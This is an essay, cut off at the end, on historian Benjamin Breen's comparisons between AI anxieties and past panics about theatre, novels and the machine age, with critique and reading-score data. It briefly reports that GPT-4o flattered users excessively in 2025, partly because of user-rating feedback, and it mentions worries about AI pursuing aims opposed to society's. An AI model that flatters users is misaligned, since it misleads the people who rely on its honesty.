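# Benjamin Breen on AI Anxieties and Past Technology Panics

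## Who Breen is and where he stands on AI

Benjamin Breen (born 1985) is an American historian of science and medicine. He writes about artificial intelligence by comparing it with older technologies and the hopes and fears they raised. UC Santa Cruz's *Faculty by Concentration* page lists him as an associate professor of history with an interest in the long-term impacts of technological change. Most of his writing on AI appears in Res Obscura, his Substack newsletter. His comparisons are relevant to a debate that many people now join with little knowledge of history, about whether the present alarm over AI resembles past alarms that came to nothing or those that proved justified.

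Breen came to AI late in his career, having trained as a historian of the early modern period, roughly 1500 to 1800. In For the Medical Record's *Interview with Benjamin Breen*, a podcast episode from Johns Hopkins University, he said his dissertation was about the drug trade in the Portuguese and British empires between about 1640 and 1755. His first book, *The Age of Intoxication*, is about the origins of the global drug trade. It won the 2021 William H. Welch Medal of the American Association for the History of Medicine, according to Hachette Book Group's *Benjamin Breen* page. His second, *Tripping on Utopia*, is about the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the beginnings of psychedelic science. The books came out in 2019 and 2024, according to Slate's *Benjamin Breen* page.

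Res Obscura ranges more widely than either book. In the first half of 2025, Breen posted about 2,000-year-old wine, child artists, the beauty of Belle Époque cities, the Sackler brothers' research on LSD, and AI. He is also working on a book about the James family and the late nineteenth century, which he calls a "prehistory of AI" in *Ghosts of the Machine Age*. Since June 2026, he has published several newsletter essays on what the newest AI models can do for historians.

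### Why he thinks AI has already changed the humanities

Breen best states his general position in *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, which he published on May 7, 2025, in response to a New Yorker article by D. Graham Burnett, a historian of science at Princeton. Burnett described a campus where people were trying hard not to notice AI. One department had drafted an anti-AI policy so broad that, read literally, it would have barred faculty from setting any assignment centred on AI. Outside reviewers urged the history department to deal with the coming disruption to its teaching and research, but the suggestion got a cool reception. Burnett thought it was madness to tell students they couldn't use the tools and then carry on as before.

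Breen suspected that many of his fellow historians disliked the article, but he agreed "wholeheartedly" with its central point. It argued that generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like) is already transforming the humanities, whether or not the technology is a good thing, and that historians can't dismiss this change as hype.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text to produce and process language. Breen counts translating, sorting and classifying text among their most compelling uses, and historians spend a good part of their time on these tasks. He expected large effects in palaeography, the reading of old handwriting, and in translation from archaic languages.

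He also argued that people who build AI now need the skills of the humanities in turn. His example was OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to a bizarre degree in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's initial fix was to change the system prompt, a set of plain-English instructions that the company gives the model ahead of a user's own words. This required better prose rather than new code. Breen contrasted this with the people who repaired a steam engine in the 1850s or an IBM mainframe in the 1950s, who probably never thought about rhetoric or tone.

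It's a good example, but Breen draws rather a lot from it. He acknowledged that the trouble had other causes, among them the weight that OpenAI gave to users' "thumbs up" ratings. He classes those as humanistic problems too, because they concern the effect of language on behaviour, but an engineer could also call the ratings a badly chosen training signal. The episode shows that whoever did the repair had to think about how wording changes what a model does, but not that OpenAI needed historians or literary critics.

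Breen's remaining reason, drawn from his own experience, is that people in the humanities with no technical training can now get a language model to write software for them. He thinks few of his colleagues understand how much this matters. By May 2025 he had made two educational games, both in the style of old text adventures.

In the first game, the player is Maria de Lima, a semi-fictional apothecary in Mexico City in the 1680s, who has to treat patients with real medical recipes from the period. The game had bugs, and the model fairly quickly began to hallucinate, or confidently make things up. In one session Breen's apothecary became a ship's surgeon, sailed to England and called on Isaac Newton, who was delighted to have her in for tea, though the real Newton was quarrelsome and reclusive. In the second game, the player is the young Charles Darwin, collecting specimens on one of the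 Galápagos Islands in 1835. This time Breen based the places and animals on Darwin's own descriptions and made it difficult to leave the island, which gave the model less room to invent. He planned to use the game alongside an in-class essay and a discussion of the reading, not in place of them.

Breen writes about AI as someone who uses it, likes much of it and has seen it go wrong firsthand. That gives him a better feel for the tools than most commentators have. It may also bias him toward optimism about what a motivated person can do with them, since he is motivated himself and has a doctorate.

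### The damage to teaching

Breen still worries about students. In the same May 2025 essay, he treats it as a "brutal fact" that chatbots are significantly damaging core parts of the educational system. Teachers complain that they can no longer assess student writing accurately because so many students hand in machine-written essays, and that they have had to devise new assignments and lesson plans. Breen accepts these complaints but thinks the greater long-term harm is to students.

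Breen argues that difficulty used to be the whole point of higher education and that language models make it optional. In his view, students who never get stuck on a piece of writing miss the pleasure of breaking through, and those who have never searched a library for hours without success don't really know what a library is for. He quoted a Columbia student from a New York Magazine article who had used AI to get through the university's core curriculum with little effort. Asked why anyone would then go to such trouble to get into an Ivy League university, the student answered that it was the best place to meet a co-founder and a wife. Breen commented, "This sucks." He had taught in the same curriculum as a postdoctoral fellow, covering the Bible one week and the Quran the next, and had learned more from it than from any other class he taught.

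The evidence for the trouble with grading is fairly direct, since teachers read the essays. Breen's claim about a generation of students who never experience focused intellectual work is a forecast, which he words as a risk. He supports it with his own teaching experience and the words of one undergraduate, but he cites no measurement of what students can or can't do. He may still be right, but the evidence for this claim is weaker.

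Breen himself offered a counterexample, again from Burnett, who had asked his students to discuss the concept of attention with ChatGPT, then edit the conversation and submit it. Burnett described reading the results as the most profound experience of his teaching career. Breen recognised the feeling from his own experiments with history simulations. He wrote that anyone who thinks you can't learn from interactive AI tutoring hasn't tried it.

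But Burnett teaches at Princeton. Breen's greatest concern about language models in humanities education is that they will widen the gap in results between students like Burnett's and students at, say, an underfunded public high school. He suspects the high school students would respond to the same assignment with much less thought and creativity. This fits his two main claims, that AI makes careful reading and writing more valuable and that it makes them harder to teach. If both are true, fewer people will acquire these more valuable skills, and they will tend to be the ones whose schools could afford small classes and attentive teachers. Breen doesn't spell out this reasoning; it is an inference from the two claims.

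He thinks teachers should respond by building their own AI assignments and tools. If they don't, he expects companies to supply products that are marketed as interactive but weaken the relationship between student and teacher. In January 2025 he and two Santa Cruz colleagues, the linguist Pranav Anand and the literary scholar Zac Zimmer, won a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities for this kind of work. The Trump administration cancelled the grant in April, but Breen said the three would continue anyway.

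### What changed in 2026

Breen's opinion of the models has risen since then. In January 2025 he had already written that the leading ones were good historians in specific domains. By September 2026 he was predicting, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026), that groups of historians working with the best current models would produce numerous advances in historical knowledge. He added that this had not been true even a year earlier, and urged AI companies and funding agencies to start paying for such work.

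He had in mind only problems that experts have already identified, with fully digitised sources and answers that someone can clearly prove or disprove. Codebreaking fits well, as does tracing a text through its translations. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Breen identified a passage from a French alchemical work that Newton had freely translated into Latin, a link that nobody seems to have made before. He also ran the model on a supposedly coded book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee took for a revelation from angels. The analysis pointed to nonsense syllables rather than a code, which Breen found plausible because he regards Dee's assistant as a charlatan.

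A week later, Breen (2026) explained step by step, in *Using Opus 5.5 to discover a new eyewitness record of the dodo*, how he had found the record. He began with a specific question from a field he knew, since he plans a book on early modern animal extinctions. He then ran a large digital archive of the Dutch East India Company through an embedding model, which turns passages into strings of numbers so that a computer can search by meaning as well as by exact words. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 read the candidate passages and ranked them for him to review. One was from a 1615 ship's log and described the crew catching tortoises, dodos, geese and parrots on Mauritius. Breen checked the specialist literature, which had a gap between 1611 and 1616, and concluded that the report was new. He thought it publishable but "not exactly earth-shattering", and he asked readers who know early modern Dutch to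 correct the translation.

His enthusiasm has a limit. In November, Breen (2026) wrote in *Research taste in history* that all views about AI and history are provisional because the technology keeps changing, and that he doesn't trust anyone who claims certainty. He says the models are getting good at "brute force" searches of archives but still lack what he calls research taste in the humanities, roughly a sense of which questions and odd scraps of evidence are worth pursuing. He blames a bland, averaged-out outlook that different companies' models share.

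### Telling a panic from a justified alarm

A moral panic is widespread alarm that a new habit or medium is corrupting people, out of proportion to the harm it does. A decline narrative is a story in which people, culture or thinking are getting worse, and it may be true or false. People often confuse the two, but recognising a decline narrative isn't enough to refute it. Breen's account of students who never learn to struggle with a page is a decline narrative, and whether it is also part of a moral panic depends on how much harm chatbots do to them.

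A panic and a justified alarm are hard to tell apart when a technology is new, because both can involve the same worried parents and indignant articles. They differ in the size of the harm, which nobody knows yet.

Historians have a better chance of finding out for past cases. Breen told For the Medical Record that we know what happened after the 1880s and 1890s, unlike the people living then. He added that the apocalyptic mood of those decades was in a sense accurate, given what came in 1914. He clearly isn't using foolish fears from the past to ridicule new ones.

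Breen traces this habit of mind to an Oxford teacher, Allan Chapman, who made him study Babylonian arithmetic in base 60 without ever quite explaining why. Breen concluded that the history of science makes sense only to someone willing to work at useless and outmoded ideas and to ask why highly intelligent people believed them. Old alarms deserve the same treatment, which means asking what the alarmed people had seen, what they expected to follow, and whether it did.

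Hindsight can also mislead. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, later generations may mistake a sensible alarm for a panic. A harm can also become so ordinary that people no longer count it. And two periods can have a similar mood for different reasons. Breen is wary of this last problem, and told the podcast's hosts that he didn't want to risk anachronism by treating the 1890s and the present as the same thing, tempting as the parallels are.

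Breen's test for problems that AI can help solve, whether someone can check the answer, is also useful for judging historical comparisons. Nobody can check whether the fear of AI in the 2020s is "like" some earlier fear in the way they can check a deciphered letter. Such a comparison can suggest what to look for now and shake a reader's confidence that this time is unique, but it can't prove that the present fear is groundless or sound.

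Three of Breen's essays draw comparisons that bear directly on AI. *The Age of Books and the Age of Brainrot*, published on October 2, 2025, is about the future of reading and thinking. *The familiar loneliness of the Kinetoscope*, from February 5, 2025, compares the 2020s with the 1890s and takes its title from an early machine that showed a film to one viewer at a time. Bunk's *Benjamin Breen* page lists the third, *Margaret Mead, Technocracy, and the Origins of AI's Ideological Divide*, without a date. In it, Breen credits Mead with helping to popularise both techno-optimism, the belief that new technology will on the whole greatly improve human life, and the idea of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

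## Fears about plays, novels and reading

In September 2025 the American journalist Derek Thompson published an essay called "The End of Thinking". An editor had asked him about the claim that AI would take everyone's job within 18 months. He thought the claim was almost certainly wrong, and wrote instead about people losing abilities they already have. He argued that people worry so much about machines that will out-skill them that they overlook how technology can de-skill them (Thompson, 2025).

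Thompson gave his evidence in *You have 18 months*, a version for the magazine The Argument. The share of Americans who read books for leisure had fallen by nearly 40% since the 2000s. Students were arriving at elite colleges without ever having read a full book for school, and many of them now let chatbots write their essays. This worries Thompson because he thinks writing is a form of thinking, so students who leave the writing to a chatbot also miss out on the thinking. He compared thinking to squatting with a weight, where a ten-second squat is harder than a two-second one and builds more muscle.

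Breen replied the next month in Res Obscura's *The Age of Books and the Age of Brainrot*. He agreed with Thompson, who he thought had stated the problem facing educators more clearly than anyone else he had read, and he assigned Thompson's essay to his students. He described his own classes as "massively distracted", and colleagues told him it was now standard to assign up to 50% less reading than a decade earlier. But he thought the discussion left out an important precedent, because critics had once accused mass-market books and periodicals of damaging attention, mental health and society.

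### The three episodes

Breen starts with the theatre, which many people in Shakespeare's England thought low-brow and even unethical. One of the playhouses' main competitors was the Paris Garden, where the entertainment included fighting bears and monkeys strapped to ponies. The Globe, Shakespeare's theatre, closed in 1642. Breen calls this the last victory in a long campaign against drama by the Puritans, Protestants who wanted a stricter reform of the English church.

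Puritans were hostile to the stage, and in 1633 one of them, the lawyer William Prynne, published an attack on it about a thousand pages long. But the closure of the theatres had more to do with war than Breen allows. Parliament ordered it on September 2, 1642, eleven days after Charles I raised his standard against it at Nottingham. Parliament cited the bloodshed in Ireland and the threat of civil war in England, called for fasting and prayer, and told the players to stop for as long as the troubles lasted. It also complained of the plays' lewdness, so Puritan feeling played some part. Parliament did not make the ban permanent or order the playhouses wrecked until 1648.

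This simplification makes the alarm look more powerful than it was. The pamphlets show that some people thought plays were corrupting, but a frightened government might have closed the playhouses anyway, so the closure isn't proof that a moral panic shut down Shakespeare's theatre. Respectable opinion was also divided, and James I was the patron of Shakespeare's company. The Puritans mostly objected to idleness, disorder and lewdness, so their objections are a poor match for present-day worries about attention spans.

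Novels are a much better match. Breen quotes the literary scholar Gary Kelly, who found disapproval of novel reading in Britain from at least the seventeenth century, peaking in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth. A 1792 book, *The Evils of Adultery and Prostitution*, blamed the "mass of novels and romances" for the profligacy of the age. Other critics complained about attention, saying that regular novel readers could rarely get through a solid, instructive book. They also described girls who read from morning to night and ruined their health.

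Breen is wrong to add that these were the same novels people now consider improving, citing Jane Austen's. Austen was a teenager in 1792 and published her first novel in 1811. The critics of 1792 were judging fiction that almost nobody reads now, and Breen himself says that an enormous number of the old novels were truly bad. So the critics may have been right about the typical novel, and later readers may have kept the few exceptions. If so, the episode gives some hope that good work will come out of short videos or AI-written text, but no hope that most of that material is harmless.

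No one in 1792 measured attention. People today treat the alarm over novels as false mainly because they like novels and can't see what harm novels did. That is reasonable, but they haven't checked whether the alarm was justified.

Breen's last example is neurasthenia, a diagnosis of nervous exhaustion that the American doctor George Beard made famous from 1869 onward. Beard blamed it on five features of modern life: the telegraph, steam engines, newspapers and magazines, the growth of science, and "the mental activity of women". Breen thinks the illness was fairly close to what people now call anxiety and depression brought on by social isolation. Alice James, sister of the novelist Henry James and the psychologist William James, suffered from it, and her mother urged her to stop reading so much.

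Breen dates the blame to the 1860s and 1870s and says it fell particularly on women's literacy. Women's mental activity is one of five items on Beard's famous list, which comes from his *American Nervousness* of 1881. Beard thought the illness was also common among hard-working professional men, and he took some pride in it as a sign of how advanced American civilisation had become, so his account was not simply one of decline. Breen is right about the treatment of women, though. The best-known remedy, the physician Silas Weir Mitchell's rest cure, kept them in bed and away from books and writing.

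Neurasthenia also differs from the other two cases because the patients really were exhausted and miserable, even though later doctors gave up Beard's diagnosis and his theory of its causes. People can be right that something is wrong but mistaken about the reason. That could be true of the current argument about reading, where there is good evidence of a decline but poor evidence about its cause.

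### When the decline began

Breen thinks the present alarm has some basis. He believes that many students who came of age in the late 2010s suffered cognitive harm. He blames what his students call brainrot, meaning influencer culture, memes, clickbait and short videos, combined with the loss of physical books at school. He thinks AI can add to this harm but didn't start it, because he places the turning point in test scores mostly between 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In those years, the first children to grow up with algorithmic feeds (streams of posts that software picks to hold a user's attention) were in school, and schools were replacing books with tablets and Chromebooks.

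In American data, the declines start a little earlier. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the main federal school tests, dates them from 2012. A separate project at Stanford, Harvard and Dartmouth used the test results of roughly 70 million younger students and found that maths and reading scores had fallen steadily since 2013, as Donald (2026) reported in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*.

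The earlier date supports Breen's claim that AI didn't begin the decline, but it fits less well with his account of what did. A 13-year-old who took a test in 2013 had not spent early childhood on algorithmic feeds, because they barely existed then. Social media in general still fits the dates, but so does a change in education policy. In the same years, states were dismantling the system that had held schools accountable for their test results under the No Child Left Behind law. The researchers suspect both causes but, according to Mahnken (2026) in *Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'*, acknowledge that they lack firm causal evidence.

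The period Breen considers also leaves out much of the later decline in reading scores. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, published its 2025 results in September 2026, nearly a year after he wrote. Average reading scores in the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries had fallen by 28 points since 2015, which the OECD (2026) equates to about a year and a half of learning. Half of that fall came after 2022. Sawchuk (2026), in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, reports a 14-point drop from 2022 to 2025, both in the United States and across the OECD.

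The steepest part of the fall coincides with the spread of chatbots, so Breen's reason for putting AI second is weaker than it was in 2025. It still has some force because many of these students had also lost schooling to the pandemic at about the age when they should have been moving on to longer texts. The OECD found that students who used AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, but weekly users of AI for general purposes did about as well as non-users. Drafting with a chatbot may make students worse, or weaker students may be keener to use one for drafting, and the PISA data can't distinguish between these explanations.

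One PISA result looks very much like what Breen and Thompson describe. The share of "hasty" readers, who go through a text quickly and get the answers wrong, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, though it is still only 9%.

Breen also wrote that the proportion of American teenagers who "hardly ever" read for fun was fast approaching 50%, more than double the proportion two decades earlier. The Hill's *Reading for fun plunges to ‘crisis’ level for US students* gives a lower federal figure of 31% who never or hardly ever read for fun. That survey covered 13-year-olds, and older teenagers may well read less, so both figures could be correct.

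According to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Federal Data on Reading for Pleasure*, the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 17% in 2020 and 14% in 2023. Most of that drop came before ChatGPT, as Breen would expect. The figure was still 14% in the newest round of the survey, which the National Center for Education Statistics' *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) describes. In 1984, it was 35%.

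How bad this looks depends on the starting year. In that same round, 13-year-olds' average reading score was not significantly different from 1971, and 9-year-olds' was higher than in 1971 and had risen since 2022. For these ages, the recent decline is from a high point around 2012. The results for older students are more worrying. Twelfth-graders' average score in 2024 was 10 points lower than in 1992, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Reading Assessment at Grade 12*.

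### From recurring fear to a choice

Breen argues that people in very different periods have believed their contemporaries were getting worse, so often that he regards the belief as part of human nature. A feeling of decline is therefore poor evidence of a real one, and he concludes that people living through a change can't really know whether a decline narrative is justified or just moral panic. They can, however, control how they respond. Eighteenth-century readers went on reading novels, worked out what to get from them, and in time kept some as literature and forgot the rest. Breen fears that if people today instead decide the decline is inevitable and irreversible, they will make it so.

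The weak step in Breen's argument is from "people always feel this way" to "we can't know". If a feeling is unreliable, people should look for better evidence, such as test scores. Breen himself uses test scores to argue that the downturn came before AI, so he can't mean that nothing about the decline is knowable. Surveys and tests can already show whether teenagers read less and understand less. Causes are harder to establish, but a school system could randomly assign some classes to draft with AI and others to write unaided, then test them all without it a year later. We may have to wait for historians to judge whether people lose more from the loss of long reading than they gain from whatever replaces it. Breen's sentence is true of that question, and he should have applied it only there.

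His fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy is more convincing, because his own evidence shows how it could happen. If teachers halve the reading because students struggle with it, students get less practice and struggle more, though Breen doesn't draw this connection himself. Thompson reported a similar suggestion from the education researcher Nat Malkus, that high schools had cut books into pieces to prepare students for standardised tests. Most teachers still assign whole books, however. K-12 Dive cited a RAND survey in which 90% of middle and high school English teachers had assigned at least one in 2024–25, although teachers of disadvantaged students assigned fewer.

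What schools do also seems to make a difference. Donald reported that reading scores rose between 2022 and 2025 only in American states that had been reforming how they taught reading, and fell in every state that hadn't systematically adopted such reforms. The researchers warn that this is far from conclusive, but it does count against the idea that nothing can be done.

Optimism can also be self-defeating. Breen ends by saying that people of the past reshaped their new media to serve human flourishing, and that "we can do the same". This may encourage some readers to do something useful, such as lending a student a book, but those who take it as a forecast have less reason to act because they expect society to solve the problem anyway.

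Breen lends students his own books and has decided to require his classes to read only physical books, including some they find by browsing the library shelves. He also lets students replace the final history essay with a web app, a data visualisation or an educational game. He expects most of them to build these with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, or a similar tool, and is fine with that provided the code and documentation come from deep thinking about historical events and sources. He says nobody knows yet whether such a project is as demanding as an essay.

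This fits his view that AI is already changing the humanities, and it's an honest experiment, but it protects reading much better than writing. Thompson's central claim was that much of the thinking happens in the act of writing, and a student in Breen's class can now finish the quarter without producing a long piece of prose. Breen agrees with Thompson's diagnosis but takes a risk with the part about writing, which may pay off. He could learn something about whether it does by questioning students in person about their sources and comparing those who built games with those who wrote essays.

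### What past panics can prove

Other writers draw much stronger conclusions from this sort of history than Breen does. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents history as a reminder that technology makes lives better, not worse. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which wonder is followed by fear, and then by legislation that protects established firms and discourages experiment. He uses this pattern to advise lawmakers, concluding that the future needs protection from the law.

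These arguments work only if past alarms count against the present one, and it isn't obvious that they do. Suppose that one new medium in ten seriously harms people's thinking, and that people raise the alarm over all ten. The alarm then gives no information about which medium is harmful, and the chance that any given medium is harmful stays at one in ten. That's a good reason to ignore the alarm and examine the medium, but not a reason to think the medium is safe.

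A record of failed warnings could still show that harmful media are rarer than people thought. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) applies this argument to predictions of cognitive decline going back to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. The paper accepts that a long run of falsified predictions should lower our initial estimate that the next one is right. It also says AI may break the pattern, because earlier tools stored and passed on the results of reasoning, while AI agents can do the reasoning itself. The argument from past failures depends on someone having shown that the old predictions were false, but people mostly just stopped worrying about novels and attention.

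They may also be remembering a biased selection of cases. Warnings that came to nothing make good anecdotes about technology panics, but people tend to think of the ones that proved right as part of the history of public health. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton was among those who warned against putting lead in petrol. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades, and it damaged children's brains. A fair list of fears that a new technology would make people stupider should include this one.

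Even the well-known panics can contain truth. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who attacked the printing press in the 1470s. His fear that cheap copies of Ovid would teach young girls to sin now sounds comic, but he also feared for the livelihood of scribes, with some reason. The article also discusses the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and notes that wages and living standards then lagged behind profits for some three decades. It predicts that opposition to AI will probably fail too, though people who fail to stop a technology can still be right about what it is doing to them.

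Some of the stories are also too neat. People who compare AI with photography like to quote the painter Paul Delaroche, who supposedly declared that painting was dead when he saw his first photograph. *Photography as historical analogy* (2026), from the newsletter nothing new under the sun, cites the art historian Stephen Bann, who argued in 2001 that the line had become a near-myth about the anxiety people assume photography caused. Breen's account of 1642 has a milder form of this problem. The event happened, but he simplifies its motive to fit his lesson.

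Breen's wording meets the most important of these objections, because he never infers that the present alarm is false. He says that students have suffered harm, and that people can't tell a justified decline narrative from a panic, so they could mistake either one for the other. When he calls classic literature the brainrot of its day, he adds that "at least many thought so". He partly meets the complaint about selective memory by mentioning all the bad novels that everyone has forgotten, but he doesn't consider forgotten warnings that proved right. He has no answer to the objection about the closure of the theatres. Two forms of entertainment and an obsolete diagnosis are also too little evidence for his closing line about human flourishing.

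None of Breen's three episodes addresses the fear of AI systems whose aims don't match society's interests. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, has written about this danger with two colleagues. In Utah Law's *Law of artificial intelligence* (2025), he draws on the record of species that had to compete for resources with a more capable one. They have generally done badly, and his main example of the more capable species is humans. The comparison is imperfect because people build AI systems, whereas other animals didn't build humans. But Tokson's worry is so different from a fear of shorter attention spans that even if every past alarm about plays and novels had been false, that would be almost no evidence against it.

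## The machine age of the 1890s and the pace of change

Breen compares worries about AI with those of the late nineteenth century. In his next book, *Ghosts of the Machine Age*, which ends in 1914, he also plans to trace some of the ideas behind AI to the decades before the First World War. He calls the nineteenth-century era of mechanisation the first machine age.

Breen is still working on the book, so nobody can judge it yet. In November 2025 he told For the Medical Record that it was at an early stage and that he hadn't decided how much to present it as a prehistory of AI rather than of a society governed by data and algorithms. Three months later he wrote that he was starting work on it. His abstract gives no publisher or publication date.

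### Galton, James and machine learning

In his abstract, Breen contrasts two approaches to science that took shape in the 1880s. In London, Francis Galton tried to reduce human life to measurements and correlations. The American psychologist William James and an eclectic group of allies studied altered states of consciousness and the supernatural. Breen writes that Galton's model "laid the groundwork for machine learning", while James valued individual experience over aggregate figures.

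Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The case for including Galton in its history rests on his work in statistics. The publisher's description of Gillham's *A Life of Sir Francis Galton* (2001) credits him with inventing correlation and regression analysis, and with founding eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

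Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Galton developed it in 1888, partly from measurements of people's height and forearm length. Suppose five people have an average height of 170 cm and an average forearm of 45 cm:

| Height (cm) | Forearm (cm) | Height minus average | Forearm minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 43 | −10 | −2 | 20 |
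| 165 | 44 | −5 | −1 | 5 |
| 170 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 175 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 47 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The products add up to 45. To put that on the fixed scale, square the height differences and add them (250), do the same for the forearms (10), multiply the two totals and take the square root, which gives 50. The correlation is 45 divided by 50, or 0.9, so in this group taller people nearly always have longer forearms. (This formula is the one Galton's follower Karl Pearson published in the 1890s. Galton himself worked from graphs.)

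Regression turns the same numbers into a prediction. Each extra centimetre of height goes with an extra 0.18 cm of forearm (45/250), so the best guess for someone 190 cm tall is 45 + 20 × 0.18 = 48.6 cm. The rule comes from the examples and requires no knowledge of anatomy. A large language model also predicts from patterns in examples, but it predicts the next piece of text, and its makers adjust billions of numbers, while Galton needed only one slope.

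That resemblance is real, but Galton was only one of many people whose work led to modern AI. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre had published the standard method for fitting a line to data in 1805. Modern AI also needed computers and artificial neural networks, which date from the 1940s. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov came closer to a language model than Galton did when he counted how often vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913.

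Breen was more careful in the podcast than in the abstract. He placed AI's beginnings as a discipline in the 1940s and 1950s, with Alan Turing and the cybernetics conferences, and traced only its empirical and philosophical background to the Victorians. His claim is reasonable if "groundwork" means collecting data on masses of people and predicting from it, but too strong if it means that Galton's work led directly to today's models.

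The contrast between the two men is also less sharp than the abstract suggests. *The scientist at the breakfast table, 1880* (Chapman, 2026) discusses Galton's investigations into a very private experience, how vividly people can picture things in their minds. James later repeated the inquiry with his own students and got similar results. He also worked on the Hallucination Census, for which psychical researchers on two continents asked sane, healthy people to report any hallucinations they had experienced. The British report alone drew on 17,000 answers. Breen told the podcast that Galton directly inspired some of the census's methods, but that its organisers used them to argue against treating the average mind as the standard.

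James may also have influenced machine learning. Breen connects him with reinforcement learning, which he describes as putting many versions of a model under something like survival pressure. That description is closer to evolutionary computation. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A better link between James and this technique is the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied under James and kept his experimental chickens in James's cellar. Thorndike formulated the principle that animals repeat actions with satisfying results. If the book treats James only as an alternative to the approach behind machine learning, it will leave out part of his influence.

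Breen is most struck by a feeling common to both periods that technology is affecting people in ways they can't control and carrying them towards either a glorious future or an apocalypse. People who feel this way tend to expect everything to change soon, but Breen doesn't.

### The blackboard in 2026

In February 2026, an essay about AI and knowledge work called "Something Big is Happening" reached 84 million views on X. Breen (2026) replied in *What is happening to writing?* He agreed with much of the essay but thought parts were overstated, other parts were disguised marketing, and AI had written large stretches of it. He suspected that the AI style was one reason the essay was so popular, and this worried him most.

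Breen also wrote that, as a historian and teacher, he felt little of the "existential dread" that such essays try to produce. He meant dread about work, not human extinction, and a forecast about who will have a job in 20 years can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

To explain why he was calm, Breen reproduced a French picture from the 1890s showing machines doing the teaching by 2000. He thought its creator might be surprised that he still uses a blackboard and chalk. He argued that culture and regulations change far more slowly than technologies, and that people in the technology sector who expect such changes within a few years are confusing the two. He can picture robot teachers dominating education by 2100, or a bit sooner.

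The picture is weak evidence for this. The artist's prediction failed because no one in 2000 had a machine that could teach a class, not because schools were slow to change. The blackboard is better evidence, because such machines exist in 2026 and Breen's university still pays him to stand in front of a class. But much else in a classroom can change while the blackboard stays. Breen has seen students hand in machine-written essays, and he now accepts software in place of a final essay.

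American factories of the same era support his case better than the picture does. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, yet electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and didn't pass half until around 1920. Owners had laid out their buildings around steam engines and long drive shafts, and they gained little from electricity until they rebuilt. Universities have a similar problem with AI because they organised their degrees, exams and jobs around human teachers.

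Breen predicts that historians and teachers will be fine for the next couple of decades because part of their work is physical. Historians read baptismal records in church basements and find books that no one has scanned. For his own research, Breen went through the notes of Margaret Mead's secretary to work out who had telephoned Mead on a certain day in 1954. By his count, the Library of Congress has digitised some 31,000 of the about 530,000 items in Mead's papers. Historians also teach in person, in a heavily regulated industry, and Breen finds it very hard to imagine a robot instructor that students would like and regulators would permit.

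He says he does archival work perhaps once a week and teaches twice a week. Historians spend much of the rest of the week reading, searching, translating and writing, mostly at a computer. A university that wanted to save money could keep the classes and stop paying for the research time. It could also hire fewer historians because families had stopped paying for history degrees, even if it never used a robot. So his argument is a much stronger case that classroom teaching will survive than that the job will survive in its current form.

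### Writers and cognitive debt

Breen is less sure about writers. He expects the market for low-end writing, such as pulpy novels and historical clickbait, to collapse, and thinks it probably already has. He concedes that the latest Anthropic models "actually write quite well". In his first job after college, in 2007, he improved the prose of a New York labour lawyer's handwritten drafts, and he says that career is now gone.

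He also expects readers to drift from mediocre books to interactive entertainment that uses text. He has made some himself, including a simulator that can drop the player into almost any historical setting. In another game, the player is an unwitting subject of the CIA's LSD experiments in 1950s San Francisco, and the screen breaks down as the drug takes hold. Breen built these with Claude Code and compared its rapid rewards to a slot machine's. He felt some shame at finding this more productive than writing, though he also thought he had learned something real about how developers think.

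This led him to "cognitive debt", a term that researchers at MIT coined for the mental drawbacks of relying on ChatGPT to write essays. Software engineers now use it for losing track of their own code. Breen quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who got lost in his own projects after having AI add whole features without reviewing them, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noticed that his ability to write code by hand was starting to fade. Their reports are believable, since anyone would expect a skill to fade without practice. But they don't show how large the loss is or how quickly practice would reverse it, and the MIT study, with only 54 participants, is too small to settle this.

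Breen thinks AI can't supply the combination of solitary effort and a shared public, in which people write alone and others read the result together and argue about it. He calls this the true "negative space" around AI, meaning the things a technology does not do or capture. He suspects that AI won't get good at creating public debate.

Breen's own essay contains an awkward counterexample. By his account, AI wrote much of "Something Big is Happening", and millions of people, including him, read it and argued about it. He could rightly answer that humans did the arguing, but they didn't seem to need a human to have written the piece.

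Breen also fears a world in which people type a prompt and experience the result alone. Early film is a partly reassuring precedent. Edison's one-viewer Kinetoscope went on public show in 1894, and within two years showmen were projecting films to full rooms. But Kinetoscope viewers had no choice but to watch alone, whereas people like AI stories partly because they are personalised, so the loneliness may last longer this time.

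### How fast things have moved since

Breen distinguishes between technical and social change, but social change needs to be divided further, because individuals adopt a technology much faster than institutions reorganize around it.

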